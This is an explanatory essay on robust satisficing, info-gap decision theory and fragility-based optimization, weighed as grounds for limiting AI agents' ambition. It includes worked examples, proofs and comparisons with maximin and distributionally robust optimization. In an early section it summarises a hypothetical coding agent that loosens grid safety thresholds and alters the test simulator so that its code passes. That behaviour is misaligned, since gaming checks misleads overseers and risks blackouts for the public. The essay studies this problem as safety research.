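# Robust satisficing and info-gap decision theory as reasons for limiting an AI agent's ambition

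## Why might an agent aim for less than the best result it can foresee?

Robust satisficing is a rule for making decisions with unreliable information. Someone who follows it decides what result would be acceptable, then picks the option that can tolerate the most error in their model of the world and still deliver that result. Info-gap decision theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim of the Technion, gives the rule a mathematical form. People have applied the theory to endangered species, monetary policy, forestry and building design.

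AI safety researchers have their own reason to be interested in agents that stop at "good enough". They worry that an AI agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, may take drastic steps that nobody wanted if it pushes for the highest score it can get. Robust satisficing looks like a possible reason for building agents with limited ambition. The AI safety literature does not seem to contain a full statement of that argument, so anyone who wants to judge it has to work out some of it first.

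### The score and the estimate

A proxy objective is the score that designers give an agent to pursue, which may differ from what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models this difference mathematically. In its example, a coding agent maintains the software that runs an electricity grid, and its proxy objective depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. These changes raise both the score and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

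A clumsy agent could not do this, since it would struggle to get a single code change accepted. Marklund and colleagues stress that in their model random or simple behavior is safe and the harm comes from competence. They prove that a sufficiently capable maximizer causes catastrophe unless its designers have conveyed an enormous amount of information about their preferences. This proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, an assumption the paper relaxes only partly. They also prove that, with a suitable proxy, some limited amount of optimization does better than the best policy chosen in ignorance, but this result does not establish how much is best. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization becomes harmful. If both papers are right, a limit is worth having,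 but it is hard to know where to set it.

Even with a perfect measure of success, an agent would still have to rely on estimates. Any analysis starts from a nominal model, which is the best available estimate of how the world works or of what an action is worth. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an agent that always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if its estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average. This is because a high estimate is partly due to the option's real value and partly due to chance error in the option's favor.

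Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out the proof, which takes one line. Write e for an option's estimated value and v for its true value. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

e(a) − v(a) ≥ e(a) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b).

The left inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as a, and the right one holds because a's estimate is at least as high as b's. Since the estimate of b has no bias, the right-hand term averages to zero over the errors, so the average disappointment on the left cannot be negative.

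Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all worth zero, whose estimates have normally distributed errors. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. With ten options the average error is 1.54 standard deviations, and the same calculation for a million options gives about 4.9. The effect is weaker when the options really differ in value. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate exceeds that option's true value by only 0.22 standard deviations on average.

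If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the only mistake is to take that estimate at face value. The ranking can go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. In an invented example, the true values of plans scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A cautious plan has an estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and a bold plan has an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining prior expectations with new evidence, each plan's expected value is its estimate divided by one plus the variance of its error, which gives 1.2 for the cautious plan and 0.6 for the bold one.

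An agent that searches a huge space of plans for the highest estimate will tend to select bold plans of this sort, because large errors produce outlying estimates. If a system has learned a proxy objective from examples, the errors are probably largest on plans unlike those examples. Maier and colleagues note that trained models generally do well on inputs that resemble their training data and go wrong on others. In this sense, the top-ranked option is the most exposed when the estimates are wrong.

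Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, in which the agent adjusts every estimate and then chooses the option with the highest adjusted value. On average, that option no longer falls short of its estimate. The agent would still be a maximizer, though less easily misled by overestimates, and if it could always make the correction, the risk of disappointment would give it little reason to aim lower. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities. Without a figure for how far off the bold plan's estimate might be, the agent cannot make the correction.

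### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk, because the gambler knows the probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody can assign reliable probabilities, perhaps because the event is unique or no record of similar events exists.

Many theorists have doubted that the second category contains anything. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage held that if the bets a person will accept are consistent with one another, an observer can infer the person's numerical degrees of belief from them. This applies even to events that happen once, so every uncertainty reduces to risk. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) used two urns to identify choices that don't fit this account.

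One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people offered $100 for drawing a red ball choose to draw from the known urn, and most choose it again when the prize is for a black ball. If these choices reveal probabilities, the first implies that red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, and the second implies the same of black. But the two chances must add up to one, so no probability fits both choices. (A minority prefer the unknown urn both times, which implies that both chances are more than even and is also contradictory.) Ellsberg put such choices to leading theorists of the day. Some obeyed Savage's axioms, while others, including Savage himself, broke them and stood by their answers after reflection.

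Ellsberg's urn examples show that careful people do not always act on probabilities, but they do not settle whether people should. Ellsberg reports the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's view that people may simply need more practice with the axioms.

The urns are also a mild case, because anyone can list the possible outcomes, a red ball or a black one. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, call this ambiguity and distinguish it from situations in which nobody can list the outcomes. Savage himself gave planning a picnic as an example of such a situation and accepted that his theory did not apply there. Both kinds count as Knightian uncertainty. The designers of the grid agent seem to face the harder kind. They can patch any failure once they have identified it, as Marklund and colleagues observe, but there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

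### Maximizing, maximin and satisficing

Expected-utility maximization is the standard rule for decisions under risk. The decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Maximin ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Satisficing means accepting any option that reaches a set level, rather than seeking the best one.

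An invented case shows how far apart the rules can land. An agent has three plans and is 90% confident in its nominal model.

| Plan | Value if the model is right | Value if the model is wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | −50 | 85 |
| Middling | 60 | 20 | 56 |
| Timid | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The maximizer chooses the bold plan. Maximin selects the timid one, but it ignores everything except each plan's worst case. A satisficer who requires at least 20 in every case can choose either the middling or the timid plan. The maximizer's choice depends on its 90% confidence in the model. If that confidence falls below about 64%, the middling plan has the higher expected value. Under Knightian uncertainty, the agent has no reliable way to tell whether its confidence should be above or below that threshold.

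The word "satisficing" in this sense comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people facing complex choices perform the calculations that economic theory assigns to them. He proposed that they look for an option that is good enough. A person selling a house, for example, sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. The seller raises this standard if acceptable offers come easily and lowers it if they do not. Searching this way can take far less calculation. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 variations, but that a player who looks for a clearly good move instead of the best one could get by with examining fewer than 100.

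In *What Makes a Good Decision*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue that satisficing can be the right standard even for a reasoner with unlimited processing power. Their example is a student choosing a college, who cannot know whether a favorite professor will leave or how her own interests will change. More thinking time would not help much, because this information does not exist yet. They argue that she should choose the college that will be satisfactory under the widest range of conditions. Simon hints at the same idea in a footnote. He gave friends and students a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could compute, and they tried to invent alternatives that depended less on the uncertain event.

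The difference between the two grounds matters a great deal for a very capable AI. Simon's ground weakens as computing gets cheaper, though it never disappears. Artinger and colleagues point out that some problems, such as chess, are too large for any mind or machine to solve exactly. But Simon's ground is a poor basis for restraint, because an agent that settles for less only because searching uses too many resources will search further whenever it has enough of them.

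Limits on what an agent can know are a more promising reason, though this argument also needs some care. A capable agent will learn a lot about the world, and it may be able to assign probabilities to much of what is uncertain to people. But if its proxy objective is fixed and it treats that objective as final, it cannot learn by studying the world whether the proxy matches its designers' wishes. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, better knowledge of the environment lets the agent find the outcomes where the proxy and the designers' preferences diverge. The ignorance that could justify restraint is therefore mainly about the value of actions, and it can persist however capable the agent becomes.

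How well satisficing performs also depends on the reason for using it. Artinger and colleagues reviewed six decades of work on satisficing and concluded that it usually does worse than optimizing when the probabilities are known, but can do better when they are not. A designer who builds a satisficing agent for a problem with known probabilities will mostly give up value without gaining anything in return.

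### What plain satisficing leaves open

An agent that accepts any result above a set threshold is still an unfinished design. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why, using the example of an AI whose task is to paint one car pink.

Capping an agent's score does not limit its ambition if the agent still maximizes its expected score. Suppose it scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It gains nothing from painting a second car, but it still prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success to one with 0.999, and it could use any amount of resources to keep raising that probability. A better rule lets the agent carry out any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. The agent may then buy a can of paint, paint the car and stop. But the rule also permits a vast project that raises the probability to 0.99999999 and,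 quite possibly, a plan in which the agent rewrites itself as a maximizer.

The three invented plans show the same gap. If the bar is an expected value of 50, the bold plan and the middling plan both pass, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the middling one. Requiring an acceptable result in every possible case would exclude the bold plan, but the designer would have to list the cases, which nobody can do under the harder kind of Knightian uncertainty. Such a strict requirement may also rule out every plan. Simon warned that his procedure does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists.

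Simon's rule was to take the first acceptable option. This works for someone selling a house, because the seller does not control the order in which buyers arrive. But Simon admitted that no theory predicts which moves a chess player will examine first. An AI that generates its own plans is like the chess player. If its search happens to produce the highest-scoring plans first, taking the first acceptable plan will usually give the same result as taking the best one.

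A satisficing agent accepts any plan that reaches a set bar, but it still needs a rule for choosing among those plans. It could choose partly by chance, as a quantilizer does by sampling from the better-scoring part of a trusted distribution of actions. Or it could follow info-gap theory and choose the plan that would still reach the bar under the largest error in the nominal model. Either rule would produce an agent that aims for "good enough", but the two can select different plans, so we need to ask which is better justified.

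## How does info-gap decision theory choose between plans?

Info-gap theory leaves open how wrong the nominal model could be. The analyst sets a target, increases the assumed error from zero, and notes how large it must be before each plan could miss the target. This avoids having to say which cases are possible, which a designer must do when demanding an acceptable result in every possible case.

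An info-gap is the difference between what a decision-maker knows and what they would need to know to decide reliably. Ben-Haim (2016), in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps*, uses the term only for ignorance that matters to the decision. He accepts that people whose models are basically correct don't need the theory, since they can pick the option those models rank highest.

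### Measuring robustness

An info-gap analysis combines a model of the system, a performance requirement and a model of the uncertainty. The theory began in engineering, and *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (Ben-Haim, 2020) introduces it with the example of a beam supported at both ends that carries an uncertain load.

The system model is a formula, R(q, u), that gives the result of a choice, q, for a given value of whatever the analyst is unsure about, u. For the beam, q is the design, u is the load at each point along its length, and R(q, u) is the largest bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load acts to bend the beam.

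The performance requirement is the target the result must meet. The result must be at least r when more is better, or at most τ when less is better, as with bending.

The uncertainty model is a family of sets, written U(h). For the beam, U(h) contains every pattern of load that stays within h of the nominal load at every point, so U(0) contains only the nominal load. A larger h gives a larger set that includes all the smaller ones. The analyst doesn't know which member of U(h) is the true load, or how large h would have to be for U(h) to include it. Since h has no upper limit, the model does not specify a worst case.

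Robustness combines these parts:

ĥ(q, r) = max { h : the minimum of R(q, u) over all u in U(h) is at least r }

The robustness of a choice is the largest h for which the worst result that any member of U(h) could produce still meets the target. For losses, the worst result is the maximum loss, which must not exceed τ. If the choice misses the target even when the nominal model is exactly right, its robustness is zero.

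Suppose the beam is 4 meters long, the nominal load is 1,000 newtons per meter along its whole length, and the beam fails if the bending moment exceeds 3,000 newton-meters. An even load of w produces a peak moment of w × 4²/8, or 2w. The worst load in U(h) is 1,000 + h everywhere, so the worst moment is 2(1,000 + h), which reaches 3,000 when h is 500. The actual load can therefore be up to 50% above the nominal load without causing a failure. The engineer can work this out without knowing how likely such an error is, or whether a larger one is possible.

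An analyst can build any knowledge of the errors into the sets. If a hidden load could only be on the left half of the beam, U(h) can allow errors only there. The uncertain quantity can also be a probability distribution, as in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011), which uses nested sets of probability densities. *Robust decision analysis for environmental management of groundwater contamination sites* (2013) calls constructing the sets the main challenge of an info-gap analysis.

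When a plan has to meet several requirements, one option Ben-Haim gives is to calculate its robustness for each and take the smallest. Suppose an agent has to paint a car pink and spend less than $100. If its plan is sure to get the car painted for errors up to 2 but might break the budget once errors exceed 0.5, its overall robustness is 0.5. Designers can therefore protect something they care about by adding a requirement for it, but a harm that no requirement covers has no effect on a plan's robustness.

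### Three plans and three targets

Suppose an agent must choose one of three plans, A, B or C, which the nominal model values at 100, 80 and 60. Each unit of error in the model can lower the value of A by up to 40, B by up to 15 and C by up to 5. Somebody has to supply these sensitivities, as well as the estimated values.

At horizon h, the lowest possible value of plan A is 100 − 40h. Setting this equal to the target r and solving for h gives its robustness, (100 − r)/40. The general formula is

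robustness = (estimated value − target) / sensitivity,

or zero if the target is above the estimate. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, derives the same formula for a choice among options with uncertain values, using the estimated error of each option's value as its sensitivity.

| Plan | Estimated value | Sensitivity | Robustness at target 90 | Robustness at target 60 | Robustness at target 40 |
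|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | **0.25** | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| B | 80 | 15 | 0 | **1.33** | 2.67 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 0 | 0 | **4.00** |

If the agent needs 90, it should choose plan A, because the other two would fall short even if the model were perfect. If it needs 60, it should choose plan B. If 40 is enough, plan C can withstand more than twice as much error as plan A. A maximizer would choose plan A in all three cases, since its choice depends only on the estimates.

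On a graph of robustness against the target, each plan is a straight line that slopes down and reaches zero at the plan's estimated value. The lines for A and B cross at a target of 68, where both have a robustness of 0.8, and the lines for B and C cross at 50, where both have a robustness of 2. The lines for A and C also cross, at about 54, but B is more robust than either of them there. So the robust satisficer chooses A for targets between 68 and 100, B for targets between 50 and 68, and C for lower targets. No plan has any robustness for a target of 100 or more, so the agent would need a lower target or a better plan.

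With no error, plan A is worth 20 more than plan B, but each unit of error can reduce its value by 25 more, so their guaranteed values cross at 20/25 = 0.8 units. Plan B is worth 20 more than plan C with no error and can lose only 10 more per unit, so their guaranteed values cross at 2 units. An analyst who could bound the error at 1 unit could skip the target and choose the plan with the highest guaranteed value, which would be plan B with 65. This rule is called maximin, and critics have argued that robust satisficing is just maximin in another form.

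### The price of robustness

Every plan has zero robustness at its own estimated value. Plan A has an estimated value of 100, but if the model's estimate is even slightly too high, the plan will deliver less. Ben-Haim concludes that a model's predicted values are a poor basis for choosing between designs.

However, the zero applies to every plan, so it can't be a reason to prefer one plan to another. Info-gap theory ranks plans by comparing their robustness at the same target. At a target of 80, plan A has a robustness of 0.5 and plan B has zero. Zero robustness also doesn't mean that a plan will probably fail. If errors in either direction are equally likely, plan A has about an even chance of delivering 100 or more. Robustness measures how much error a plan is guaranteed to survive, not its probability of success, although Ben-Haim proves that the two rank options the same way under certain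 conditions.

A lower target makes a plan more robust, because any error that leaves the plan above a higher target also leaves it above the lower one. To gain one unit of robustness, the agent must lower its target by 40 under plan A, 15 under plan B, and 5 under plan C. Ben-Haim calls this reduction the cost of robustness.

His engineering example is a metal plate with a drilled hole. When the plate is under load, stress builds up around the edge of the hole, and the designer wants to keep the stress concentration factor low. One option is to leave the hole as drilled. The estimated factor is 2.0 if the hole is a perfect circle, but drilling may leave small blemishes that raise the stress sharply. The other option is to polish the hole, which removes the blemishes but distorts its shape slightly, raising the estimated factor to 2.9. The robustness curves for the two options cross at 3.3.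 If the factor must stay below 3.3, the unpolished hole is more robust. If a higher factor is acceptable, polishing is more robust, so the designer should polish the hole despite its higher estimated factor.

Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma because the option that looks better but is less well understood is often a new technology. An unpolished hole isn't a new technology, but the choice has the same structure. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) argues that no general rule, such as always trying to improve or never fixing what works, can settle these dilemmas, because the choice depends on what the decision-maker needs. If the current technology clearly fails to meet a critical need, they should change it. If it reliably meets the need, they should keep it.

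Robust satisficing therefore does not always make an agent cautious, because a high target can require a risky plan. At a target of 90, the rule selects plan A, the most error-prone of the three, with a robustness of only 0.25.

The theory does not supply the target. In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, Ben-Haim (2001) describes it as a free parameter, which people often settle by going back and forth between possible targets and the robustness each would allow. In the three-plan example, someone who began by asking for 70 would see that the best available robustness is 0.75 and that accepting 50 would raise it to 2, and might well decide that 50 is enough. Ben-Haim therefore presents robustness as an aid to exploring options and says that the theory does not identify a unique rational decision. An agent acting on its own would need someone to set the target beforehand,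 or a rule for setting it.

### Opportuneness

Models can also be wrong in a favorable direction. The theory's other main measure, opportuneness, is the smallest error that would make a windfall possible. If w is a result well above the target,

β̂(q, w) = min { h : the maximum of R(q, u) over all u in U(h) is at least w }

A low number is better here, because it means a small surprise could be enough to produce a windfall. Suppose errors can raise each plan's value by as much as they can lower it, and a value of 120 counts as a windfall. The numbers are then 0.5 for plan A, 2.67 for plan B and 12 for plan C. Plan A does best because of the same sensitivity to errors that makes it fragile.

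Ben-Haim expects most decision-makers to rely on robustness and to use opportuneness for fine adjustments. In his later work on risk analysis, he suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options. He also points out that the two measures don't always conflict, and that near the point of greatest robustness, giving up a little robustness can sometimes increase opportuneness a lot.

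Designers who want an agent with limited ambition should be wary of both suggestions. At a target of 68, plans A and B are equally robust, and opportuneness would break the tie in favor of A, the bolder plan.

### When the modest plan wins

The robust satisficer sometimes gives up a higher estimated value for more protection against error. Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, shows when this can happen in linear models, where the worst possible result gets worse in proportion to h. He proves that the robustness lines of two options cross at a positive level of robustness if and only if the option with the higher estimate is also more sensitive to error. If the lines do not cross, the option with the higher estimate is more robust at every target that either option can meet.

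Suppose plan A could lose only 4 per unit of error instead of 40. Its robustness would be 2.5 at a target of 90, 10 at a target of 60 and 15 at a target of 40. It would be more robust than the other plans at every target, so the robust satisficer would choose the same plan as the maximizer, though for a different reason. The two would also agree if all three plans were equally sensitive to error, because their robustness lines would be parallel. This matches Smith and Winkler's result for equally noisy estimates.

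If two plans have equal estimates, the maximizer is indifferent, but one can still be more robust than the other. Ben-Haim considers an investor whose assets all have the same estimated return but differ in uncertainty. If there are two assets and one's return is twice as variable as the other's, his formula puts 80% of the money into the steadier asset and 20% into the other. This mixture is about 12% more robust than buying only the steadier asset, because the shape he gives U(h) rules out extreme errors in both returns at once. If both errors could be extreme together, buying only the steadier asset would be more robust.

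Even when the lines cross, they may cross at a target too low to affect the choice. Suppose plan B could lose 38 per unit of error instead of 15. Plan A, at 40, would still be more sensitive, so the lines would cross, but only at a target of −300. Anyone who needed a positive result would choose plan A. Ben-Haim gives the condition for a crossing at a positive target: the option with the higher estimate must have a lower ratio of estimated value to sensitivity. Plan A's ratio is 100/40, or 2.5. Plan B's original ratio is 80/15, or about 5.3, which satisfies the condition. With a sensitivity of 38, plan B's ratio falls to about 2.1, and the condition is no longer met.

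So the bolder plan has to be more sensitive in proportion to its estimated value. This condition is demanding because any estimated value above the target adds robustness. For example, a plan D with an estimated value of 1,000 and a sensitivity of 50 would be ten times as sensitive as plan C, but at a target of 40 its robustness would be 19.2, compared with 4 for plan C. A robust satisficer that needed only 40 would still choose plan D. Plan C would be the better choice at that target only if plan D's sensitivity exceeded 240.

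Ben-Haim applies the same reasoning to an animal that must decide whether to keep feeding where it is or move to another patch. He measures error as a fraction of the estimated food supply. Suppose the animal expects to get 100 units of energy if it stays, and 150 if it moves, less 30 for the journey. A maximizer would move, because 120 is more than 100. But if the animal needs 50 units to survive the night, it will get enough by staying even if the food is 50% below the estimate, and by moving only if the food is no more than 47% below, so a robust satisficer stays. If it needs 80 units, the figures are 20% and 27%, so it should move. The two options are equally robust when it needs 60 units, and moving is more robust when it needs more than that.

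Now suppose the journey uses up 60, so that moving yields only 90. Both the maximizer and the robust satisficer stay, however much food the satisficer needs. In this model the robust satisficer may stay when the maximizer would move, but never the reverse.

In the three-plan example, and in any linear example of this kind, whenever the two rules disagree, the robust satisficer's choice has both a lower estimate and a lower sensitivity than the other rule's choice. To that extent, robust satisficing favors modest plans. But a plan with a low estimate and a low sensitivity can still use enormous resources, because neither number measures the scale of what the agent does.

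Ben-Haim also uses crossing curves to explain Ellsberg's urns. In this version, the known urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and the prize is $1,000. Most people choose the known urn whichever color wins. Suppose they guess that the unknown urn is half white, and that the fractional error in this guess can be five times as large as the fractional error in their estimate of the known urn's odds. When black wins, the known urn has both the higher expected prize and the lower uncertainty, so the curves do not cross. When white wins, the unknown urn has a slightly higher estimated expected prize, $500 against $490. The curves then cross at a target of about $488, and anyone who would be satisfied with an expected prize below that should choose the known urn.

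This explanation fits the choices people usually make, but it depends heavily on the assumption about errors. If people were equally unsure about the two urns, the lines would not cross, and the robust satisficer would choose the unknown urn when white wins.

Defining the target differently can also keep two plans' robustness curves from crossing. Ben-Haim analyzes a choice between two lotteries with known probabilities but uncertain prize values. The decision-maker's target is a premium, the amount by which the chosen lottery must beat the other one. He finds that a robust satisficer then behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximizer.

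For example, plan A's estimated lead over plan B is 20. If the errors in the two values are independent, each unit of error can shrink that lead by up to 40 + 15 = 55. Plan B's estimated lead over plan A is −20, and each unit of error can shrink it by the same amount. The lines for the two choices are therefore parallel, and plan A is more robust at every premium it can meet.

This matters for AI agents because the ignorance that could justify restraint is mainly about the value of actions. If designers want an agent to be able to settle for plan B or C, they have to state its target as a level of performance, such as a value of 40. If they tell it to outperform its alternatives by some margin, it will choose plan A.

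## How does operations research formulate robust satisficing?

Info-gap robustness measures how much error a plan can withstand before it misses its target, but not how badly the plan could miss if the error is larger. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like inventories and investments, have developed a version of robust satisficing that accounts for the size of the miss. *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2023) sets out the model that most later work in the field builds on.

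### Fragility

The model starts from an estimated distribution, P̂, of whatever is uncertain. This is often just the recorded data, with equal weight on every observation. The true distribution may be a different one, P. Given a target loss τ, the decision-maker looks for the option x that allows the smallest number k ≥ 0 for which

E_P[loss(x)] − τ ≤ k · d(P, P̂) for every distribution P.

Here E_P[loss(x)] is the option's average loss if P is true, and d(P, P̂) is the distance from P to the estimate. The left side is the amount by which the expected loss exceeds the target. The smallest k that works for an option is its fragility. If an option has a fragility of 3, its expected loss can exceed the target by at most 1.5 when the true distribution is 0.5 away from the estimate, and by at most 6 when the distance is 2.

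Most papers use the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, this is the shortest average distance the sand has to travel to turn one heap into the other.

Long and colleagues give axioms for fragility and prove what form a measure that obeys them must take. The formula implies that fragility is zero for an option that meets the target under every distribution, and infinite for one that misses it under P̂ itself, because the distance is then zero and no k can make up the difference. It also implies that doubling both the target and every loss doubles the fragility.

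Diversification can also reduce fragility. If two projects each satisfy the inequality, with fragilities k₁ and k₂, adding the inequalities shows that the pair's fragility is at most k₁ + k₂. It can be less than this sum if the errors that hurt one project help the other.

As Li, Xu and Zhan (2024) explain in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, Long and colleagues suggest setting the target as

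τ = (1 + ε) × the lowest expected loss that any option achieves under P̂,

where ε is a tolerance rate. If the best estimated loss is 50 and the tolerance is 10%, the target is 55. With a tolerance of zero, only the estimated optimum qualifies, and the satisficer chooses what a maximizer would.

A target set this way depends on the available options. If an agent discovers a plan with an estimated loss of 20, its target drops to 22, and a plan with a loss of 50 no longer qualifies. So a cleverer agent would have a stricter target, which is a drawback for designers who want to limit its ambition. They could fix τ in advance, but they would then need another way to justify the number.

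### A different choice from the same three plans

Fragility and info-gap robustness can favor different plans. Take plans A, B and C again, with estimated values of 100, 80 and 60, which can fall by up to 40, 15 and 5 per unit of error. Let the size of the error serve as the distance. At an error of h, a plan's shortfall per unit of error is at most

sensitivity − (estimated value − target) / h.

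As h grows, the second term shrinks toward zero. So if errors can be arbitrarily large, the fragility of any plan whose estimate meets the target equals its sensitivity, and the rule is to choose the least sensitive of these plans.

| Target | Most robust plan (info-gap) | Least fragile plan |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A | A |
| 70 | A | B |
| 60 | B | C |
| 40 | C | C |

When the fragility rule and info-gap theory disagree in this example, the fragility rule always chooses the more modest plan. The difference is even clearer with plan D, which has an estimated value of 1,000 and a sensitivity of 50. At a target of 40, info-gap theory prefers plan D to plan C. The fragility rule prefers plan C because D's losses grow ten times as fast as C's as the error increases, and under extreme errors this outweighs D's higher estimated value.

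This result depends on allowing for enormous errors. If the error could never exceed 10 units, plan D would always be worth at least 500, so its fragility would be zero. Plan C could fall to 10, which is 30 below the target, so its fragility would be 3.

*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) shows that the fragility rule and the info-gap rule are the two ends of one family of rules, in which the permitted shortfall is (k × distance)^p. When p is 1, this is the fragility rule. As p increases, the guarantee gets stronger for small errors and weaker for large ones. In the limit, the rule chooses the option that meets its target over the widest radius, as info-gap theory does. A designer therefore has to decide how much large errors should count, as well as what the target should be.

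### When the distance is a KL divergence

The model has a neat solution when the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, defined as

KL(P‖P̂) = E_P[log(P/P̂)].

For a given k, the constraint holds for every P if the highest possible value of E_P[loss] − k·KL(P‖P̂) is no more than τ. To find that value, let Z be the average of exp(loss/k) under P̂. Then define a new distribution P* by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(loss/k)/Z. This makes costly outcomes more likely, and dividing by Z keeps the total probability at one. Substituting P* into the definition of the divergence gives, for any P,

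E_P[loss] − k·KL(P‖P̂) = k·log Z − k·KL(P‖P*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. So the right side is highest when P equals P*, where it is k·log Z. The constraint on every possible distribution therefore reduces to one condition, with the average taken under P̂:

k·log E[exp(loss/k)] ≤ τ.

The left side approaches the ordinary expected loss as k grows large, and the worst loss that has positive probability under P̂ as k shrinks to zero.

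Suppose plan 1 loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing, while plan 2 always loses 1.5.

| Plan | Expected loss | Fragility at τ = 1.2 | Fragility at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | about 25 | about 6.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | infinite | 0 |

At a target of 2, the robust satisficer chooses plan 2, even though its expected loss is higher. At a target of 1.2, only plan 1 is feasible.

The figure of 6.6 is the value of k that solves k·log(0.9 + 0.1·exp(10/k)) = 2. It is determined by the distribution in which the chance of losing 10 is about 33% instead of 10%. Under that distribution, Plan 1's expected loss is about 3.3, which is 1.3 above the target, and the divergence from the estimate is about 0.2. Dividing the excess loss by the divergence, before rounding, gives roughly 6.6.

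In economics, the left side of the condition is the sure loss that a person with exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion, would consider as bad as the gamble if their degree of risk aversion were 1/k. The least fragile plan is therefore the one that such a person would still accept in place of a sure loss of τ at the highest degree of risk aversion. With this distance, robust satisficing closely resembles ordinary caution about risk, and the target determines how cautious to be.

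Plan 2 has a fragility of zero only because P̂ assigns no probability to any loss other than 1.5. The KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that allows an outcome P̂ rules out, so the constraint places no limit on losses under such a distribution. If plan 2 could fail in an unforeseen way, the calculation would not reflect it. Li and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance partly to avoid this restriction. It allows unseen outcomes, but someone still has to specify the possible outcomes and the distances between them.

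In the fragility model, KL divergence compares two distributions that both describe the world, and it measures how wrong the agent's beliefs might be. AI researchers often use KL divergence instead to measure how far an agent's policy departs from a reference policy, such as human behavior. A plan unlike anything a human would do can still have zero fragility if its estimated results are steady enough.

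### Choosing a target or choosing a radius

Distributionally robust optimization starts from the same estimate, but the decision-maker chooses a radius r instead of a target. The rule is to minimize the worst expected loss over all distributions within a distance r of P̂:

minimize over x: the maximum of E_P[loss(x)] over all P with d(P, P̂) ≤ r.

Supporters of robust satisficing have two main complaints about distributionally robust optimization. One is that its guarantee covers only distributions within the chosen radius, so if the true distribution lies just outside, the analysis puts no limit on the loss. The other is that people find it hard to choose a radius. In the two-plan example, distributionally robust optimization switches from plan 1 to plan 2 when the radius exceeds about 0.012, while robust satisficing switches when the target reaches 1.5. A manager may well know whether a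 loss of 1.5 is acceptable, but few people would know whether to set the radius, a KL divergence, above or below 0.012.

The two methods are closely related, though. If an option has fragility k at target τ, its expected loss at any distance up to r is at most τ + k·r. Under standard mathematical conditions, distributionally robust optimization amounts to choosing the option and target that minimize this sum. *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing* (Wang, Ran and colleagues, 2025) proves that with the Wasserstein distance and a convex objective, the methods have the same family of solutions. Each radius corresponds to a target that leads to the same decision, and any performance guarantee for one method carries over to the other.

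Convexity matters because it lets the decision-maker blend options. With a short list of separate plans, a target may have no matching radius. Suppose plan B had an estimated value of 70 and a sensitivity of 20. At a target of 70 it would be less fragile than plan A, so the robust satisficer would choose it. But no radius would select plan B, because plan A has a higher guaranteed value for errors below about 1.1 units and plan C does for larger errors. If the agent could put a quarter of its effort into A and the rest into C, the mixture would have the same estimated value as plan B and a sensitivity of only 13.75, so there would be no reason to choose plan B.

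Where the equivalence holds, robust optimization can produce every decision that robust satisficing can, so the advantage of robust satisficing must come from people being better at choosing targets than radii. Wang and colleagues find in experiments that the two methods perform differently, depending on how people select the parameters.

Li and colleagues tested this on linear regression, using losses that change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the data. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the average error plus the radius r times the size of the coefficients. Robust satisficing finds the smallest coefficients that keep the average error at or below τ. Each tolerance ε matches a particular radius. The methods had similar errors on new data at their best settings, which were a radius of about 0.215 and a tolerance of about 28.5%. But when the parameter was up to 15%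 away from its best value, distributionally robust optimization's error rose as high as 0.30, compared with 0.125 for robust satisficing.

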